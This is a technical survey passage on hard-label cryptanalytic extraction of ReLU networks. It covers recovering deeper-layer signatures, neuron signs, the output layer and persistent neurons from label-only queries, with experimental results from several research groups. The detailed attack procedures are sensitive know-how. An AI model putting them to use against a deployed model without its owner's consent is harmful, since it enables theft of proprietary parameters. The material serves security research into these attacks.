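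With sorting out of the way, these are the results for layers beyond the first, along with the first layer of the larger network:

| Network and layer | Dual-point search | Signatures recovered | Time | Largest parameter error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, layer 2 | labels only | 64 of 64 | 4.2 hours | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| MNIST, layer 3 | labels only | 26 of 64 | 6.6 hours | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| CIFAR-10, layer 1 | victim's gradients | 256 of 256 | 6.4 hours | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
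| CIFAR-10, layer 2 | victim's gradients | 238 of 256 | 4.2 hours | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

The attacks in the MNIST rows took about 1.8 billion and 4.9 billion label queries. Chen, Tang and colleagues stopped at 26 neurons in the third layer to keep the comparison with the original test practical, so that result doesn't show that the other 38 can be recovered. In the CIFAR-10 network's second layer, sorting with the victim's true neuron identities also gave 238 signatures, so better sorting wouldn't have recovered the other 18. The 100,000 dual points didn't contain enough information about them.

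### When an earlier layer is wrong

The attacker computes F from the recovered weights, so any error in an earlier layer carries over to the normals in the next. In the MNIST network, the largest error grew from about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the first layer to 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ in the third, even though Chen, Tang and colleagues used the victim's exact parameters for all preceding layers when recovering each layer. An attacker using recovered weights would also have the errors inherited from earlier layers.

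Carlini and colleagues argue that higher precision solves this problem, since using k times as many bits shrinks rounding errors exponentially and makes the arithmetic only about k² times slower. But part of the error comes from rounding on the victim's server, and the attacker can't control that server's precision.

A missing neuron has no effect at bends where it is inactive, because its row of F would be zero there anyway. At bends where it is active, its contribution to the normal matches no row of F, so the equation m = FᵀG usually has no exact solution. The attacker can recognise and discard these bends, but then cannot measure the weights that connect the missing neuron to the next layer. If ten neurons were missing and each was active half the time, only about one bend in 1,000 would be unaffected.

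A neuron with the wrong sign makes the same equations unsolvable wherever it is active, because the attacker believes it is inactive there. Where the neuron is actually inactive, F contains a row it shouldn't. The equations have a solution, but the neuron's entry in G is zero because it contributes nothing to the boundary. An attacker who kept only the bends whose equations have a solution would conclude that every neuron in the next layer gives this neuron's output a weight of zero.

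Chen, Tang and colleagues saw such mistakes when they ran the sign recovery of Carlini and colleagues on the 64-wide MNIST network. It got some signs in the deeper layers wrong or failed to determine them. They therefore used the victim's parameters for the preceding layers in all their experiments on fully connected networks.

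## Deciding which side of each neuron is active, and recovering the output layer

A signature shows where a neuron's critical hyperplane lies, but not on which side of it the neuron is active. The attacker has to determine this side, given by the neuron's sign, for every neuron in a layer before starting on the next layer.

If a neuron's true value is v, the victim passes ReLU(v) to the next layer, while a copy with the wrong sign passes ReLU(−v). The two outputs differ by v, which varies with the input, so the attacker can't compensate by adjusting the neuron's outgoing weights or a later bias. In the next layer, this mismatch causes the unsolvable equations and false zero weights described in the previous section.

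A layer of d neurons has 2ᵈ combinations of signs. The attacker could try the next layer with each combination and keep the one that gives consistent equations. With 16 neurons there are 65,536 combinations, which an attacker could check given enough time. With 256 neurons there are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. The attack recovers one layer at a time, so the counts for different layers add up instead of multiplying, but even a single layer of 256 neurons has too many combinations to try. Attacks on wide networks therefore need a way to decide the signs without trying every combination.

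### Walking along the boundary from a bend

Logits tend to change faster on the side of the critical hyperplane where the neuron is active, so an attacker who sees them can compare the rates on the two sides. Labels don't reveal those rates, so Carlini and colleagues instead measure how far the decision boundary runs on each side before it bends again.

The idea is easiest to see in a network with two neurons in each of two hidden layers:

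f(x) = ReLU(y₁ + 2y₂) + 2·ReLU(3 − y₁) − 10, where y₁ = ReLU(x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₂).

The boundary bends at (0, 2), where the first-layer neuron that computes x₁ switches. To the left of this point, y₁ stays at zero and the boundary is the line x₂ = 2. Nothing in the second layer changes there, so an attacker who follows the boundary left never meets another bend. To the right, y₁ grows and the boundary follows −x₁ + 2x₂ = 4. It bends again at (3, 3.5), about 3.4 from the first bend, where the second-layer neuron that computes 3 − y₁ switches off. The attacker correctly concludes that the first-layer neuron is active on the right.

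For a neuron in any layer, the procedure is:

1. At one of the neuron's dual points, use the recovered weights to compute a direction n̂ perpendicular to its critical hyperplane.
2. Project this direction onto the piece of decision boundary on one side. If the piece has the unit normal m̂, the attacker walks along n̂ − (n̂·m̂)m̂. On the other side, they do the same with −n̂.
3. On both sides, measure the distance to the first bend that a neuron in a later layer causes.
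4. Count one vote for the side with the shorter distance, and repeat from other dual points of the same neuron. The side with more votes is taken to be the active one.

In a wide layer, the attacker needs many votes because other neurons in the layer also change during the walk. Their changes reach the later layers on both sides, so the boundary also bends on the inactive side, sometimes sooner than on the active side.

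### Why the active side should bend sooner

Suppose a small step changes the target neuron's value by ε. If the layer's weight vectors point in unrelated directions, the same step changes each of the other d − 1 neurons by about ε/√d, up or down. On the active side, the target's change is part of the layer's output, whose total change has length

√(ε² + (d − 1)·ε²/d) ≈ √2·ε.

On the inactive side, the ReLU blocks the target's change and leaves

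√((d − 1)·ε²/d) ≈ ε.

If the values in later layers change in proportion, they change about √2 (1.4) times as fast on the active side and reach zero in a correspondingly shorter distance. The width d cancels, so this ratio should be the same for narrow and wide layers.

Carlini and colleagues checked this on their CIFAR-10 network by reading its internal values. They give 1.2 as the average speed ratio, but the layers differ a good deal:

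| Hidden layer | Neurons | Output change, active side ÷ inactive side | Dual points where later neurons moved faster on the active side | Same share for the worst neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | infinite | 100% | – |
| 2 | 256 | 1.20 | 96% | 64% |
| 3 | 256 | 1.21 | 82% | 59% |
| 4 | 64 | 3.2 | 100% | – |

The first layer has 3,072 inputs and only 256 neurons, so the attacker can find a direction that changes the target neuron and no other. On the neuron's inactive side, moving in that direction changes nothing in the later layers, as in the small example. The fourth layer has 64 neurons and receives input from 256, which probably explains why the attacker has more control there than in the two middle layers.

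A ratio of 1.2 means that the other neurons together change about one and a half times as much as the target, whereas the derivation assumed the two changes would be about equal. The derivation also treats all the other neurons as active. If half of them are inactive, the predicted ratio rises to √3, or about 1.7, even further from the measurement. The estimate therefore gets the direction of the effect right but not its size in layers 2 and 3.

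A modest difference in speed gives a weak vote, because the distance to the next bend also depends on which later neurons are close to zero. If bends occur at random along the walk and are 1.2 times as frequent on the active side, the first bend comes sooner on that side with probability 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. With a ratio of √2, the probability is about 59%.

### Bends from earlier layers, and the last hidden layer

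Only bends from later layers provide evidence about the sign, because neurons in earlier layers and other neurons in the target's own layer switch at the same place whether or not the target is active. The attacker can recognise the bends these neurons cause because a neuron's signature determines the position of its critical hyperplane even when its sign is unknown.

The simplest response is to discard the dual point. In their experiments, Carlini and colleagues instead followed the boundary through the bend. They took the normal of the new piece, projected the direction of travel onto that piece and kept walking, adding up the distances until a later neuron switched. Sometimes the walk kept running into the same earlier neurons, and they discarded the point. They also describe a variant that continues through several later bends to get more evidence from each dual point.

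No ReLUs follow the last hidden layer to bend the boundary, so for neurons in that layer the attacker instead walks along the boundary between the two tied classes until it meets the region of a third class, and compares the distances on each side of the neuron. The outputs tend to change faster on the active side, so a third class should overtake the tied pair sooner there. A two-class network has no third class, so the method can't determine signs in its last hidden layer, or any signs at all if it has only one hidden layer.

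### How many votes are enough

Suppose that after N votes the leading side has a share p of them. If the votes were coin tosses, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability α of a particular side getting such a large share:

α ≤ exp(−2(p − 0.5)²N).

For a chosen α, the attacker therefore needs

N ≥ ln(1/α) / (2(p − 0.5)²).

Carlini and colleagues call 1 − α the confidence level. For 99% confidence, ln(1/α) is 4.605. If 55% of the votes agree, the attacker needs 4.605/0.005, or about 920 votes. The attacker needs about 100 if 65% agree and about 10 if all agree.

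Because the attacker takes whichever side leads rather than choosing one in advance, the bound on the chance of error should strictly be doubled, which raises the 920 votes to about 1,060. To keep the chance of choosing the wrong side for any neuron in a layer of 256 to at most 1%, the attacker needs about 2,200 votes per neuron at a 55% success rate. The number of votes per neuron grows only logarithmically with the layer's width, while a search over all combinations of sides grows exponentially.

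Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that random votes would produce such a large majority, but it doesn't guarantee that the majority favours the active side. The attacker relies on the argument about speeds for that, and that argument is a heuristic. If some neuron's inactive side usually bent sooner, more votes would make the attacker more confident in the wrong sign.

### Results on the CIFAR-10 network

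In their experiment, Carlini and colleagues used the boundary walk to find the correct sign of all 832 hidden neurons. They collected at least 100 votes per neuron in layers 1 and 4 and at least 1,000 in layers 2 and 3.

| Hidden layer | Correct signs | Average dual points per neuron | Lowest confidence | Average confidence | Average time per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 of 256 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 4 minutes |
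| 2 | 256 of 256 | 1,142 | 86.27% | 99.39% | 28 minutes |
| 3 | 256 of 256 | 1,275 | 88.06% | 99.48% | 58 minutes |
| 4 | 64 of 64 | 876 | 98.17% | 99.63% | 39 minutes |

In the first layer every vote was right, so about ten dual points would have been enough. Walks in the fourth layer often ran into neurons of the same or earlier layers, so 876 dual points yielded few votes.

Thirteen neurons, six in layer 2 and seven in layer 3, ended their first run with a confidence of 75% or less, which means the leading side had at most 526 of the 1,000 votes. Carlini and colleagues ran these neurons again from fresh dual points and obtained higher confidence, though the lowest figures in the table are still well below 99%. An attacker could do the same, since the confidence level depends only on the votes.

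Sign recovery took about 8.5 hours, running 64 neurons at a time on 256 processor cores. This excludes the time to find the dual points and measure their normals, because the experiment supplied both, along with the exact earlier layers, as in signature recovery. According to Ito and colleagues, the implementation also read neuron switches from the network's internal states. The result is good evidence that the votes favour the active side in this network, but it doesn't show that an attacker could collect the votes from labels.

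### What makes the walk difficult with labels alone

Ito and colleagues argue that detecting bends reliably would take many queries. A normal measured from labels contains some error, so a long straight walk drifts off the boundary, and the attacker has to tell this drift from a real bend. The attacker may miss several bends by taking long strides, and avoiding this with short strides takes a very large number of queries.

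Bends from earlier layers make this worse. After each one, the attacker has to measure a new normal close to the bend, where the old piece of boundary can interfere. Even once the attacker has recovered the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, measuring one normal takes about 256 × 40, or 10,000, queries. If every walk met just one earlier bend, 1,142 dual points with two walks each would take about 23 million queries for a single neuron in layer 2. Errors in the normals would also weaken the votes, so the attacker would need more dual points.

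In a later version of their paper, Carlini and colleagues carried out the whole attack using only labels, on a network with 32 inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons each and 10 outputs. Ito and colleagues point out that Carlini's team constructed this network instead of training it. The weight vectors within each hidden layer are perpendicular to one another, and the biases make each neuron active on about half of the sampled inputs.

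This makes the signs much easier to recover. The attacker looks for dual points where every neuron in the earlier layers is active. If the attacker moves away from such a point on the inactive side, nothing changes in later layers until an earlier neuron switches. So if a later neuron switches first, the attacker must be on the active side, and no statistics are needed. The argument is exact if the measurements are precise enough, but it depends on the perpendicular weights. Such dual points are also hard to find in trained or ordinarily initialised networks.

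### Comparing normals instead of walking

The sign-recovery method that Ito and colleagues published in September 2026 uses only the dual points and normals that the attacker has already collected for the signatures, so it requires no walk and no new queries.

The boundary's normal contains a multiple of the neuron's weight vector only on the active side of a bend. The normal on that side should therefore tend to lie closer to the signature's line. Its cosine with the signature may be positive or negative, so the attacker compares the squared cosines for the two sides.

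For neuron 1 of the three-input network, whose weights are a multiple of (1, 0, 1), the two bends from the earlier section give:

| | Bend A | Bend B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal where the neuron is inactive | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, −1) |
| Squared cosine with the signature | 0 | 0.25 |
| Normal where the neuron is active | (2, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Squared cosine with the signature | 0.89 | 0.25 |

Bend A clearly indicates the correct side, but bend B favors neither, so the attacker has to combine several bends, as with the walk.

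In a first version of the method, the attacker converted the signature into a direction in the input space and compared it with the normals measured there. This worked in the second layer of a randomly initialised network, but it got worse with depth and was of little use in a trained network. The map F from the input to the target layer stretches some directions and shrinks others, and this distortion dominates the cosines.

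To remove it, the attacker solves m = FᵀG for each normal, as in signature recovery, and compares the signature with G. If F has rank r and k other neurons in the layer are active, the squared cosine should average about 1/r on the inactive side and 1/r + 1/k on the active side. Ito and colleagues found that this prediction fits a random network well but not a trained one. Training makes the weights of different neurons point in similar directions, so the inactive side's normal can also lie close to the signature.

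Their signature-weighted cosine corrects for these shared directions. The attacker projects all the layer's signatures onto the directions that F can reach, and combines those of the other neurons into a matrix

C = Σ wⱼwⱼᵀ.

The unknown signs cancel because each vector appears twice in its term. The attacker multiplies both the signature and G by C^(−1/2) before taking the cosine. This shrinks the directions in which the other neurons have large weights and stretches those in which they have small ones. Ideally, C would contain only the active neurons, but the attacker doesn't know which neurons are active without the signs.

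If half of the neurons in each layer are active, this correction roughly doubles the extra term on the active side. The squared cosines then average 2/d on the inactive side and 6/d on the active side. Let D be the difference between the two squared cosines at one dual point. Treating the cosines as independent, normally distributed numbers gives D an average of 4/d and a variance of 80/d², so the average over N dual points lies

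√N · 4/√80 ≈ 0.45·√N

standard errors from zero. To reach three standard errors, the attacker needs 45 dual points, whatever the width of the layer. By the same calculation, the version without the matrix C would need 90.

These figures assume that the signature is unrelated to the inactive side's normal, that the neurons' contributions to the boundary vary independently around zero, and that the target's own contribution is small compared with the rest. A trained network may not meet these assumptions, so the method is a heuristic, like the boundary walk. The part of the derivation that predicts the doubling did hold up in an MNIST-trained network, where values were within about 3% of the prediction.

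### When one bend settles the sign

In some layers, linear algebra determines the sign without any assumption about randomness. The inactive side's normal G is a combination of the weight vectors of the other active neurons. If these vectors don't span all the directions that F can reach, the attacker can identify the inactive side by testing which of the two normals lies in their span.

In the three-input network, the other two neurons have the weights (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −2), which span all vectors whose first coordinate is zero. At bend A, (0, 1, 0) passes the test and (2, 1, 2) fails. At bend B, where the cosines tied, (0, 1, −1) passes and (1, 1, 0) fails, so the attacker identifies the active side there too.

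Ito and colleagues call this the projection-based method. It always applies to a first layer that has no more neurons than inputs. In a network with 784 inputs and 128 first-layer neurons, for example, the other 127 vectors span at most 127 of the 784 dimensions. The method doesn't need later bends or a third class, so it also works on two-class networks with one hidden layer, where the boundary walk fails.

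In deeper layers, the other neurons usually span everything that F can reach, so both normals pass the projection test. The attacker can shrink the span by leaving out neurons that are inactive at a given dual point, but only if they already know those neurons' signs. In practice, they can first use the cosine to determine the clearest signs, then leave out the neurons that these signs show to be inactive and recompute the cosines for the rest. Once nearly all the signs are known, the projection test may apply at some dual points, where it can confirm or correct the signs.

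If the arithmetic is exact and the span includes all the other active neurons, the projection test proves which side of the neuron is active. The exceptions are when the neuron's weight vector lies in the span of the others, or when the neuron contributes nothing to the boundary at that bend. Measured normals contain error, so the attacker has to choose how close to the span a normal must be to count as in it, and the result is no longer guaranteed.

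### How well the new method works

Ito and colleagues compared the signature-weighted cosine with the boundary walk on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained on MNIST. Both methods used the same 50 dual points per neuron, with exact normals, signatures and earlier layers. The walk again had access to the network's internals. They excluded persistent and dead neurons from the comparison.

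| Hidden layer | Neurons tested | Correct with the cosine | Correct with the boundary walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 127 | 105 |
| 3 | 128 | 128 | 85 |
| 4 | 128 | 128 | 80 |
| 5 | 126 | 123 | 67 |
| Total | 510 | 506 | 337 |

The cosine reached three standard errors for 456 of the 510 neurons and gave the correct active side for all 456. The four mistakes were among the remaining 54 neurons, and the projection-based method corrected them.

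The boundary walk is meant to use far more than fifty dual points, so the last column understates what it can do. But the column also shows how unreliable single votes are. If all the neurons in a layer were equally difficult, the results would imply that a single vote is right about 56% of the time in layer 2, 53% in layer 3, 52% in layer 4 and 51% in layer 5. At 51%, Hoeffding's inequality requires 23,000 votes, and 67 correct signs out of 126 is hardly better than guessing. The walk's success on the CIFAR-10 network may therefore not carry over to deeper networks.

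A complete attack has to work with recovered weights instead of exact ones, so Ito and colleagues add a step to correct wrong signs. If all the signs are right, every measured normal is a combination of the signatures of the neurons active on its side. They count the normals that break this rule, flip the sign that reduces the count the most, and repeat until no single flip helps. The rule is exact, but flipping one sign at a time is not guaranteed to find the correct signs.

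They ran the complete attack, using only labels, on four networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. It recovered all 316 hidden neurons that were active on more than 1% of random inputs. The attack made billions of queries, but none of them were used to recover signs. For the networks with four hidden layers, sign recovery took less than two minutes in total. However, an attacker could also try all 65,536 sign combinations in a layer of 16, so these networks don't show that the attack needs the method to be feasible. The layers of 128 neurons test this better, but the method was given exact inputs for those layers.

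Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), who also developed the Normal Rank Check, published *Normal Alignment*, a sign-recovery method for label-only attacks. Wu and colleagues list it among the procedures that have replaced searching all sign combinations.

### Recovering the output layer

The output layer has no ReLUs, so it has no signatures or signs to find. The 2025 attack of Carlini and colleagues stops before this layer. Canales-Martínez and Santos (2025), in *Extracting Some Layers of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, point out this omission and present a technique for recovering the layer. In the CIFAR-10 network, the output layer contains only 650 of the 935,370 parameters, but the copy can't produce a label without it.

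Canales-Martínez and Santos also give faster methods for contractive layers, which have fewer neurons than the layer before. In the CIFAR-10 network, the first and fourth hidden layers are contractive, but the two in between are not. Their methods worked on some networks trained on CIFAR-10. The number of queries and the running time both grow polynomially, so adding these methods to the 2025 attack doesn't affect the claim that it is polynomial.

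Each boundary between two classes reveals the difference between their rows in the output layer. Let y be the outputs of the last hidden layer, which the attacker can now compute for any input. If class i has the output weights uᵢ and bias aᵢ, the boundary between classes i and j satisfies

(uᵢ − uⱼ)·y + (aᵢ − aⱼ) = 0.

Every boundary point gives one such equation for the differences uᵢ − uⱼ and aᵢ − aⱼ. With enough points on the same boundary, the attacker can solve for both differences up to a common factor, without measuring any normals.

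As with a linear classifier, the attacker relates the factors of different boundaries by requiring the differences to add up. Suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons and the logits are 2y₁ + 1 for "dog", y₁ + y₂ for "cat" and 4 for "car". The attacker finds these three boundaries, each scaled so that the coefficient of y₁ is 1:

- dog and cat: y₁ − y₂ + 1 = 0
- dog and car: y₁ − 1.5 = 0
- cat and car: y₁ + y₂ − 4 = 0

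The dog–cat difference must equal the dog–car difference minus the cat–car difference, so the attacker looks for factors s, p and q with

s·(y₁ − y₂ + 1) = p·(y₁ − 1.5) − q·(y₁ + y₂ − 4).

The coefficients of y₂ give q = s, and those of y₁ give p = 2s. The constants also agree, since −3s + 4s = s. The attacker sets s = 1 and the "car" output to zero, which gives 2y₁ − 3 for "dog" and y₁ + y₂ − 4 for "cat". These are the true logits minus 4, so the labels are the same. One query away from the boundaries, at y = (3, 0), confirms that s is positive, because the copy's "dog" output there is 3 and the victim's label is "dog".

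Near any point where three classes tie, the attacker normally finds all three boundaries. Two wouldn't be enough, because their factors could vary independently. With ten classes, the attacker can solve for all the differences in one system of equations. The output layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 9 × 65 = 585 unknown differences, and one overall scale remains free, so the attacker needs at least 584 independent boundary points. At 40 queries per point, this takes about 23,000 queries, less than a fifth of the number needed to measure one normal at the input.

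The attacker can avoid these queries, because the dual points from the earlier stages already lie on the boundary. Each last-layer neuron must be active at some of the points used for each class, or its weights for that class drop out of the equations. In their complete attack, Ito and colleagues recovered all ten output rows of all four networks without further queries. Each copy gave the same label as its victim network on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random inputs.

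## Neurons that rarely or never switch, and whether the attack is polynomial

To recover a neuron, an attacker needs places where it bends the decision boundary. Given enough of these bends, each stage of the 2025 attack takes polynomial time, but the whole attack is polynomial only if the attacker can also find enough bends of every neuron with polynomially many queries. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (posted in October 2025 and revised for the cryptography conference Crypto 2026), Ito and colleagues dispute that the attacker can. In deep networks they found neurons that switch so rarely that collecting their bends could take exponentially many queries. They also developed a way to recover later layers without those bends.

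### What the polynomial claim assumes

Carlini and colleagues don't prove a theorem about the running time of their attack. They describe algorithms whose cost is polynomial in the number of dual points, and they estimate how many dual points each neuron needs by assuming that active and inactive neurons are evenly distributed. They name three exceptions, none of which they expect in normally trained networks:

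- a neuron that has no influence on the shape of the decision boundary
- a system of k equations in k unknowns whose determinant is exactly zero, so that the attacker can't solve it or go on to later layers
- a network that somebody built to resist the attack

The list doesn't include neurons that bend the boundary only in a tiny part of the input space. The almost dead neurons in the CIFAR-10 network were a mild case of this problem. Carlini and colleagues responded by collecting more dual points, but they give no limit on how many a deeper network might need. For sign recovery, they found enough critical points of every hidden neuron using random inputs between −5 and 5.

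### Dead and persistent neurons

Ito and colleagues define dead and persistent neurons relative to a distribution of inputs. A neuron is dead at level q if it is active on at most a fraction q of the inputs, and persistent at level q if it is inactive on at most a fraction q. If q is well below 1/N, an attacker limited to N queries will probably never see such a neuron switch.

The search for a dual point starts from two random inputs. If a neuron is active on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it is active on exactly one of the two is 2p(1 − p). This is ½ for a neuron that is active half the time, and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for one that is inactive on one input in a billion. If each neuron's share of the bends is proportional to this chance, and the network has 1,000 other neurons that are active half the time, the rarely inactive neuron would account for about one bend in 250 billion.

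Missing a dead neuron does little harm, but a persistent neuron sends a changing value to the next layer on nearly all inputs, so a copy without it is wrong almost everywhere. To recover the next layer without that neuron, an attacker could use only the bends where it is inactive, and there are practically none.

### How rare switching becomes in deep networks

Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, five on MNIST (average test accuracy 94.7%) and five on Fashion-MNIST (84.8%). Using random Gaussian inputs, they recorded for each layer the smallest share of inputs on which any neuron was active, and the smallest share on which any was inactive. Both shares fell roughly exponentially with depth, as they did in an untrained network tested on a billion inputs. Some neurons never switched in the sample, so their true probability of switching is too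 small for the experiment to measure but may not be zero.

They also collected a million dual points and found that each neuron's share of them was strongly proportional to 2p(1 − p), so a neuron that rarely switches also rarely bends the boundary.

These figures describe only the most one-sided neuron in each layer and don't show how common such neurons are. In the tests of cross-layer extraction, three networks trained on MNIST had one persistent neuron out of 64, two out of 128 and 13 out of 256 in their fourth layers. Other networks had fewer. In the MNIST network on which the same team compared sign-recovery methods, only two of the 512 neurons in layers 2 to 5 were persistent or dead. Ito and colleagues also note that a score-based attack from 2024 found no persistent neurons in its network.

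A rough calculation for an untrained network shows why depth matters. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a layer's outputs for two unrelated inputs point partly in the same direction. In a very wide layer with random weights and no biases, if the vectors coming in are at an angle θ, the cosine of the angle between the vectors going out is

(sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ) / π.

Two unrelated inputs are about 90° apart, and after the first layer the cosine of the angle between their vectors is 1/π, or about 0.32. Each further layer brings the vectors closer together. Eventually every input produces nearly the same vector, and a neuron whose weights point in roughly the same direction as that vector is active for almost every input.

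Let c be the cosine between the vectors that reach a layer. A neuron's average value over all inputs differs from neuron to neuron with a standard deviation proportional to √c. The value of a single neuron differs from input to input with a standard deviation proportional to √(1 − c). In a layer of 256, the most one-sided neuron has an average about 2.9 standard deviations from zero. To switch, its value must therefore fall 2.9·√(c/(1 − c)) standard deviations from its own average. If the values follow a normal distribution, the chances are:

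| Layer | Cosine c | Chance that the most one-sided of 256 neurons is in its rarer state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 2 × 10⁻² |
| 4 | 0.60 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 0.74 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 8 | 0.81 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

Each extra layer lowers the chance by a factor of ten or more. Suitable biases can prevent this, as in the network that Carlini and colleagues built for their label-only experiment.

Ito and colleagues measured the exponential decline but didn't prove it must happen, and their training setup may have favoured it. All biases started at zero and the learning rate was only 10⁻⁵, so the trained networks may have stayed close to their random starting point. Many deep networks use batch normalisation, which recentres each neuron's values during training and would probably make persistent neurons rarer.

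An attacker who waits for random inputs to make a neuron switch also needs exponentially many queries, but one who chose inputs deliberately might need far fewer. Using larger inputs wouldn't help in the untrained network, because without biases, doubling the input doubles every neuron's value and switches none of them. Starting from real images might work better, since a neuron that never switches on random noise could still switch between a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 7.

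### What happens if the attacker leaves the neuron out

A small network shows the effect on the next layer. Let the first layer have two neurons,

y₁ = ReLU(x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 100),

and let a second-layer neuron compute z = y₁ + 2y₂ − 203. If the attacker's inputs are never larger than about 10 in either direction, neuron 2 is always active. Its ReLU has no effect, so

z = ReLU(x₁) + 2(x₁ + x₂ + 100) − 203 = ReLU(x₁) + 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3.

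The second-layer neuron's critical surface has normal (3, 2) where x₁ is positive and (2, 2) where x₁ is negative. An attacker who knows only neuron 1, with weights (1, 0), can't explain either normal.

In a wide layer the mismatch is less obvious, and the attacker gets an answer that is slightly wrong. Suppose a target neuron has weights wᵢ, and the attacker hasn't recovered neuron k in the layer before it. As the input moves within one of the target's dual spaces, the target's value stays at zero, so the changes Δyᵢ in its inputs must cancel:

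Σ wᵢ·Δyᵢ = 0.

Without neuron k, the attacker looks for weights that make the sum over the other neurons zero, but the true weights make that sum −wₖ·Δyₖ. The attacker therefore gets the weights that minimize the total mismatch, which are usually not the true ones.

Ito and colleagues prove an upper bound on the angle between the attacker's answer and the true weights, excluding the entry for neuron k. The bound contains the factor |w·β|, where βᵢ is the average of Δyₖ·Δyᵢ over the collected bends. Their proof also shows that w·β = −α·wₖ, where α is the average of Δyₖ², so the factor is zero only if neuron k has zero weight in the target.

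The theorem assumes that the attacker has enough bends to determine the remaining weights, and it excludes some exact coincidences. Under these conditions, the proof's formula for the attacker's answer also implies that the error is nonzero unless β points along the true weights. More bends don't remove the error, because α and β are averages that converge as data accumulates.

To measure the error, Ito and colleagues trained networks with 16 to 256 neurons per layer. They treated one persistent neuron in the ninth layer as missing and recovered neurons in the tenth layer from up to 50 dual points each. The measured error was close to the bound, and additional dual points helped less and less. As the layer width d grew, 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the estimated and true weights, shrank roughly as d^(−1.12) on MNIST and d^(−1.51) on Fashion-MNIST. Doubling the width would divide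 it by 2.2 to 2.8, but the attacker can't choose the victim's width. The experiment also assumed that the attacker could still sort the bends by neuron, which a missing neuron may prevent.

In the first version of their paper, Ito and colleagues wrote that the existing attack "definitely fails" if a neuron is truly persistent. In the revised abstract, they wrote that such a neuron "can prevent the attack from proceeding" and concluded that extraction is "not always polynomial time". The revised wording fits the evidence better, because the theorem holds only under certain conditions and the exponential decline comes from experiments.

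### Recovering the combined effect from the next layer

Cross-layer extraction uses the fact that an always-active neuron acts as a linear function. The attacker can't see it switch, but its weights appear in the bends of the next layer. In the example, the attacker treats the second-layer neuron as if it received three inputs, the recovered output y₁ and the original inputs x₁ and x₂. In these coordinates its critical surface is flat:

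y₁ + 2x₁ + 2x₂ = 3.

Suppose the attacker has found three of its bends:

| Bend (x₁, x₂) | Combined coordinates (y₁, x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (−1, 2.5) | (0, −1, 2.5) |
| (−2, 3.5) | (0, −2, 3.5) |

Subtracting the second row from the other two gives (1, 2, −2.5) and (0, −1, 1). The only vector perpendicular to both, up to scaling, is (1, 2, 2). Its first entry is the weight of neuron 1 in the second layer. The other two entries, (2, 2), are the weights (1, 1) of the persistent neuron multiplied by its outgoing weight of 2.

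In the copy, the attacker replaces neuron 2 with x₁ + x₂, without a ReLU or a bias, and the second-layer neuron computes y₁ + 2(x₁ + x₂) − 3. The −3 includes the contribution of neuron 2's original bias of 100. The copy agrees with the victim wherever the victim's neuron 2 is active. At (300, −500) that neuron is inactive, and the second-layer neuron's value is 97 in the victim but −103 in the copy.

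In a larger network the attack proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker recovers every neuron in the layer that switches often enough, including its sign.
2. At each remaining bend, they combine the outputs of these neurons with all the outputs of the layer before. Two matrices describe how this combined vector changes. M covers any small movement of the input, and L covers only movements within the dual space.
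3. They group the bends that come from the same neuron in the next layer and find the vector v that is perpendicular to the changes in L but not to those in M.
4. They split v into the next-layer neuron's weights for the recovered neurons and the combined weights of the persistent neurons.
5. They repeat this for several next-layer neurons, add linear units to the copy to replace the persistent neurons, and go back to the ordinary method for the next layer.

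Step 3 needs a new test, because the combined coordinates depend on one another. In the example, y₁ = x₁ wherever x₁ is positive, so the vector (1, −1, 0) is perpendicular to every change there, whether or not the input stays on the critical surface. The ordinary rank test would count this as a match and accept every pair of bends. Ito and colleagues instead look for the v that maximises

Σ ‖vᵀMⱼ‖² / Σ ‖vᵀLⱼ‖²,

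where the sums run over the bends in a group. Vectors like (1, −1, 0) no longer count, because at bends where they are perpendicular to everything they add nothing to the numerator. This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, which standard software can solve. A large gap between the two largest eigenvalues indicates that the bends belong together.

### Counting persistent neurons

If a layer has several persistent neurons, each next-layer neuron reveals only a weighted sum of their weights. Suppose there are two, with weights (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the attacker obtains these sums from three next-layer neurons:

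- (1, 2, 1)
- (2, 1, −1)
- (1, −1, −2)

The third vector is the second minus the first, so only two are independent. The attacker concludes that the layer has two persistent neurons. If the attacker knows the architecture, any neurons that are neither recovered nor persistent must be dead.

The attacker can't determine the two original weight vectors, but any two independent vectors from the list can replace them, as long as the next layer's weights change to match. For P persistent neurons, this leaves P² numbers undetermined in their weights, plus P biases that merge into the next layer. If a neuron never switches on any input, a copy with a linear unit can still compute exactly the same function. Ito and colleagues write that extraction is impossible if a neuron is truly persistent, which is true only of its individual weights and bias.

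A copy that treats rarely switching neurons as if they never switch is still correct on most inputs. If the attacker treats P neurons as persistent and D as dead, and each is in the unexpected state on at most a share q of inputs, then all of them are in the expected state on at least a share 1 − (P + D)·q. On those inputs, a copy that is otherwise exact gives the same output as the victim. With 100 such neurons and q = 10⁻⁶, the copy is correct on at least 99.99% of inputs. This guarantee covers only the distribution on which the attacker measured q, so the copy could do worse on real images if q was measured on random noise.

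### How well cross-layer extraction worked

Ito and colleagues tested the method on the three MNIST networks with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons in the fourth layer, using dual points from the fifth. To test the grouping, they compared 1,000 correct groups of bends with 1,000 groups in which one bend came from another neuron. Three bends were enough to tell the two kinds of group apart in the networks with 128 and 256 neurons per layer, and four were enough in the network with 64.

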